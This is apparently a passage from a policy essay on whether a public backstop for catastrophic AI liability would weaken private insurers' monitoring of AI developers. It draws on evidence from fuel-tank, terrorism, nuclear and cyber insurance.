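The best evidence that public coverage can remove a useful monitor comes from underground fuel tanks, mostly at gas stations. Michigan ended a public program that paid to clean up leaks, leaving tank owners to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saving over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they leaked.

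Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* reports that more than 30 states were still running public funds, and suggests that these states could get similar benefits by pricing risk the way private insurers do. If so, the harm from public coverage comes largely from how governments price it, and a backstop with a good risk-based premium might avoid much of that harm.

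The comparison with AI is loose, however. By these figures, Michigan would have had roughly 15,000 leaks in eight years without the switch, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from. An average cleanup cost $125,000, which an insurer could pay in full. Michigan's program covered these ordinary losses, whereas an AI backstop that started at $25 billion would leave them to private insurers. The study is therefore a warning mainly against a public layer that starts low.

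Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, explain that insurance can work better than fines or safety rules because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and regulators don't have enough staff to check every firm. Smaller AI developers could clearly escape fines the same way. But a shortage of staff is mostly not a problem in regulating frontier AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a government that could afford to insure them could also afford to hire inspectors.

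Trout argues that insurers reduce harm most when the risks are catastrophic. In his reading of the research on pollution, insurance did little good or even some harm when the pollution was routine, but reduced catastrophic spills and leaks. However, two of the four works he cites for the catastrophic cases are these fuel-tank studies, and a $125,000 cleanup is too small to call catastrophic.

### What the terrorism program changed

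The absence of a government backstop doesn't ensure that private insurers will monitor a risk. Before September 2001, the United States had no terrorism backstop, yet insurers usually included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After September 11, the price per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

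For evidence of moral hazard in the later federal program, Trout and colleagues cite Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance* (2011), which describes the program as free federal reinsurance for industry losses of up to $100 billion. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky used data on hundreds of businesses to compare how insurers spread their risks in terrorism insurance and in ordinary property insurance. They found that the government's involvement led insurers to diversify less.

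Suppose an insurer can cover ten $100 million buildings on one street or ten in different cities. An attack that destroys the street would cost it $1 billion, while an attack on one city would cost it $100 million. If the government pays everything above $200 million, the insurer's loss on the street falls to $200 million, and it has much less reason to spread its coverage across cities.

This is moral hazard, but it involves insurers' own choices and doesn't show that building owners hired fewer guards. Fewer guards wouldn't always be worse for the public, because attackers may move from a well-protected building to the one next door. Deliberate misuse of AI raises a similar problem, since a criminal blocked by one developer can try another's model, but accidents don't.

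The finding is still a useful warning about AI, because an insurer with free reinsurance might cover thousands of businesses that all depend on one model. A single flaw would then cost the government more. The government could discourage this by charging insurers more when their clients rely on the same developer.

The study also offers some support for crowding in. Insurers' liquidity concerns had less effect on how much coverage they supplied when the government was involved, so a shortage of cash probably kept fewer of them out of the market. It is harder to tell whether the program displaced private reinsurance. Congress has reduced the government's exposure at several renewals, so researchers could check whether private reinsurers filled the gap each time.

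### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear insurers are the closest match to the inspectors that supporters of an AI backstop have in mind. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private companies with a monopoly on some required coverage, can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on its engineers' inspections. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. The engineers kept inspecting even though the Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability, so a limit on large losses doesn't necessarily stop insurers from monitoring.

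The pool's incentive to make reactors safer comes mostly from accidents far smaller than the worst ones. With a $500 million policy, halving a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident saves insurers only $25,000 a year per reactor. But if the yearly chance of an accident large enough to use up the policy is one in 400, halving it saves $625,000. Across 95 reactors, that comes to about $59 million a year, enough to employ many engineers. Because the pool is a monopoly, no competitor can take over a plant's insurance after the pool has paid to make the plant safer.

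A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core was one in 400. The government's best-known estimate at the time was one in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) bases his praise of nuclear insurers' accuracy on this comparison.

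But a high premium can reflect caution as well as knowledge. If insurers charged five times the expected loss because they were unsure, a premium that seemed to imply a one in 400 chance of loss would mean they believed the chance was about one in 2,000. They may have been right partly because they charged so much for uncertainty.

Insurers can also estimate a risk well without reducing it. At an annual risk of one in 400 per reactor, the roughly 70 American reactors operating in 1979 would have had a serious accident about every six years. That year, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. Insurers had been covering reactors for more than two decades, and any checks they had made did not prevent the accident.

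The owners responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, described in the section on liability and care. They also insure damage to their own plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues call critical to the industry's self-regulation. Property insurance can give a mutual more reason to inspect than liability insurance gives the pool. A mutual that would pay $2 billion to repair a plant has four times as much at stake in an accident as a liability pool with a $500 million limit.

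Critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit. But federal regulators and the industry's own inspectors were also working to prevent incidents, and utilities had a financial reason to do the same, because they earn more when their reactors run without interruption. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline was due to insurers.

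The size of the private layer gives the crowding-out argument some support. After adjusting for inflation, the pool's maximum coverage is not much higher than it was in 1957. This could be because public protection discouraged insurers from expanding, or because they had reached the limit of what they could afford to lose.

### Do insurers make anyone safer?

Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate their clients, even without a government program. Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known favorable case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which Trout draws on heavily. They argue that insurers gather information about risks, decide which safety measures are worth requiring, and keep the savings when a client has fewer accidents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and they crash-tested cars long before the federal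 government did.

Abraham and Schwarcz are more skeptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarizes one of their objections, an insurer that pays to make a client safer may then lose that client to a competitor. Suppose an insurer spends $20 million to reduce a developer's expected claims from $100 million to $70 million a year. A competitor can offer the developer a $75 million premium the following year. The first insurer would have to charge $90 million to cover claims and recover its $20 million in one year, so it may not spend the money.

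The skeptics' best recent example is cyber insurance, which grew without a dedicated federal backstop, so crowding out can't explain its failures. For years, insurers relied on long questionnaires that clients filled out once a year. After some attacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written account might prove negligence. This can reduce what an insurer pays, but it also keeps the client from learning how to prevent the next attack.

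Schwarcz and Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), similarly doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in a way that encourages developers to reduce risk. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a self-published memo, describes how this could happen. An insurer might put two labs in the same risk class although only one of them tests its models thoroughly. If the careful lab's expected claims are $50 million and the careless lab's are $150 million, but each pays a $100 million premium, the careful lab subsidizes the careless one.

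Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, and insurers generally require protections such as multi-factor authentication. He also points out that cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion.

That figure shows that insurers charged enough overall, but it is weak evidence that they made clients safer, because an insurer can profit from careless clients if premiums are high enough. As Trout acknowledges, cyber policies also stay profitable partly because they exclude or limit coverage of catastrophes, the losses that matter most here.

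He argues more convincingly that insurers can discourage risky activity with crude prices. Even if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it can charge more to a developer that deploys more agents, though this doesn't reward care. AI insurers also have one advantage over nuclear insurers, because they can attack a live model to find its weaknesses. Doing the same to a working reactor would be too dangerous.

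Trout thinks insurers would monitor developers well only under fairly demanding conditions. He wants the law to require a few frontier developers to buy large policies for catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. A single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover them all, so it would keep the benefits of its safety research. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a captive insurer, which would depend too much on its parent to act as a check. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

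He also wants strict liability because negligence law could give an insurer, especially a monopoly, an incentive to keep safety standards low. Under negligence law, courts often compare a developer's precautions with normal practice in the industry. If one insurer covers every developer, a safety improvement at one of them could raise the standard for all the others and increase the claims the insurer has to pay. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays whether or not its client met the standard.

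### Where the public layer would have to start

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects private catastrophe coverage to run out somewhere above $500 million per developer, which is the obvious place for a backstop to start. In the worked example, a public layer starting there would leave the insurer saving only $2.5 million a year. Trout would require at least $2 billion, which would raise the saving to $10 million. That might pay for a small team of engineers, but not the $50 million program.

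In that example, monitoring is worth its cost to private insurers only if their layer is at least $10 billion, and this threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cut the chance of disaster by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.5, the layer would have to be $20 billion, about the most Trout thinks private insurers could cover. If the chance of disaster were only 0.1% a year and monitoring halved it, the layer would have to be $100 billion. Private insurers would then pay for monitoring only if it also prevented enough smaller losses to justify the cost, as in the nuclear pool.

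Ordinary insurers therefore can't provide a large enough layer alone. A mutual or industry pool would have to cover most of the losses between $2 billion and the start of the public layer, which is $25 billion in the coverage tower at the beginning. With a $23 billion share, the half-point reduction would be worth $115 million a year to the pool's members, so the pool would be the natural employer of the inspectors. It would also need enough money to pay its claims, because a mutual whose members expect the government to rescue it has less reason to inspect anyone.

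The government could start paying at a lower level of losses if private insurers and the pool kept a share of the losses above that point. If the public layer began at $2 billion but left them 10% of losses above that, they would pay $11.8 billion in a $100 billion disaster. Monitoring would then save them $59 million a year, enough to justify the program, but they would still need to raise the $11.8 billion.

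Congress could also require inspections as a condition of the backstop, regardless of who bears the loss. But inspectors who work for a fee have less to lose by approving a careless developer than an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster.

So little private catastrophe coverage for AI exists today that a backstop starting at $2 billion would have almost nothing to displace. It could still prevent a larger market from developing, and nobody could observe the inspectors that market might have hired. Congress could partly test for this by announcing that the starting point will rise from, say, $2 billion to $10 billion over ten years. If private insurers or a mutual filled the gap at each step, the earlier public coverage had probably been displacing some private coverage. If they didn't, developers and their potential victims would bear the uncovered losses until Congress changed the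 schedule.
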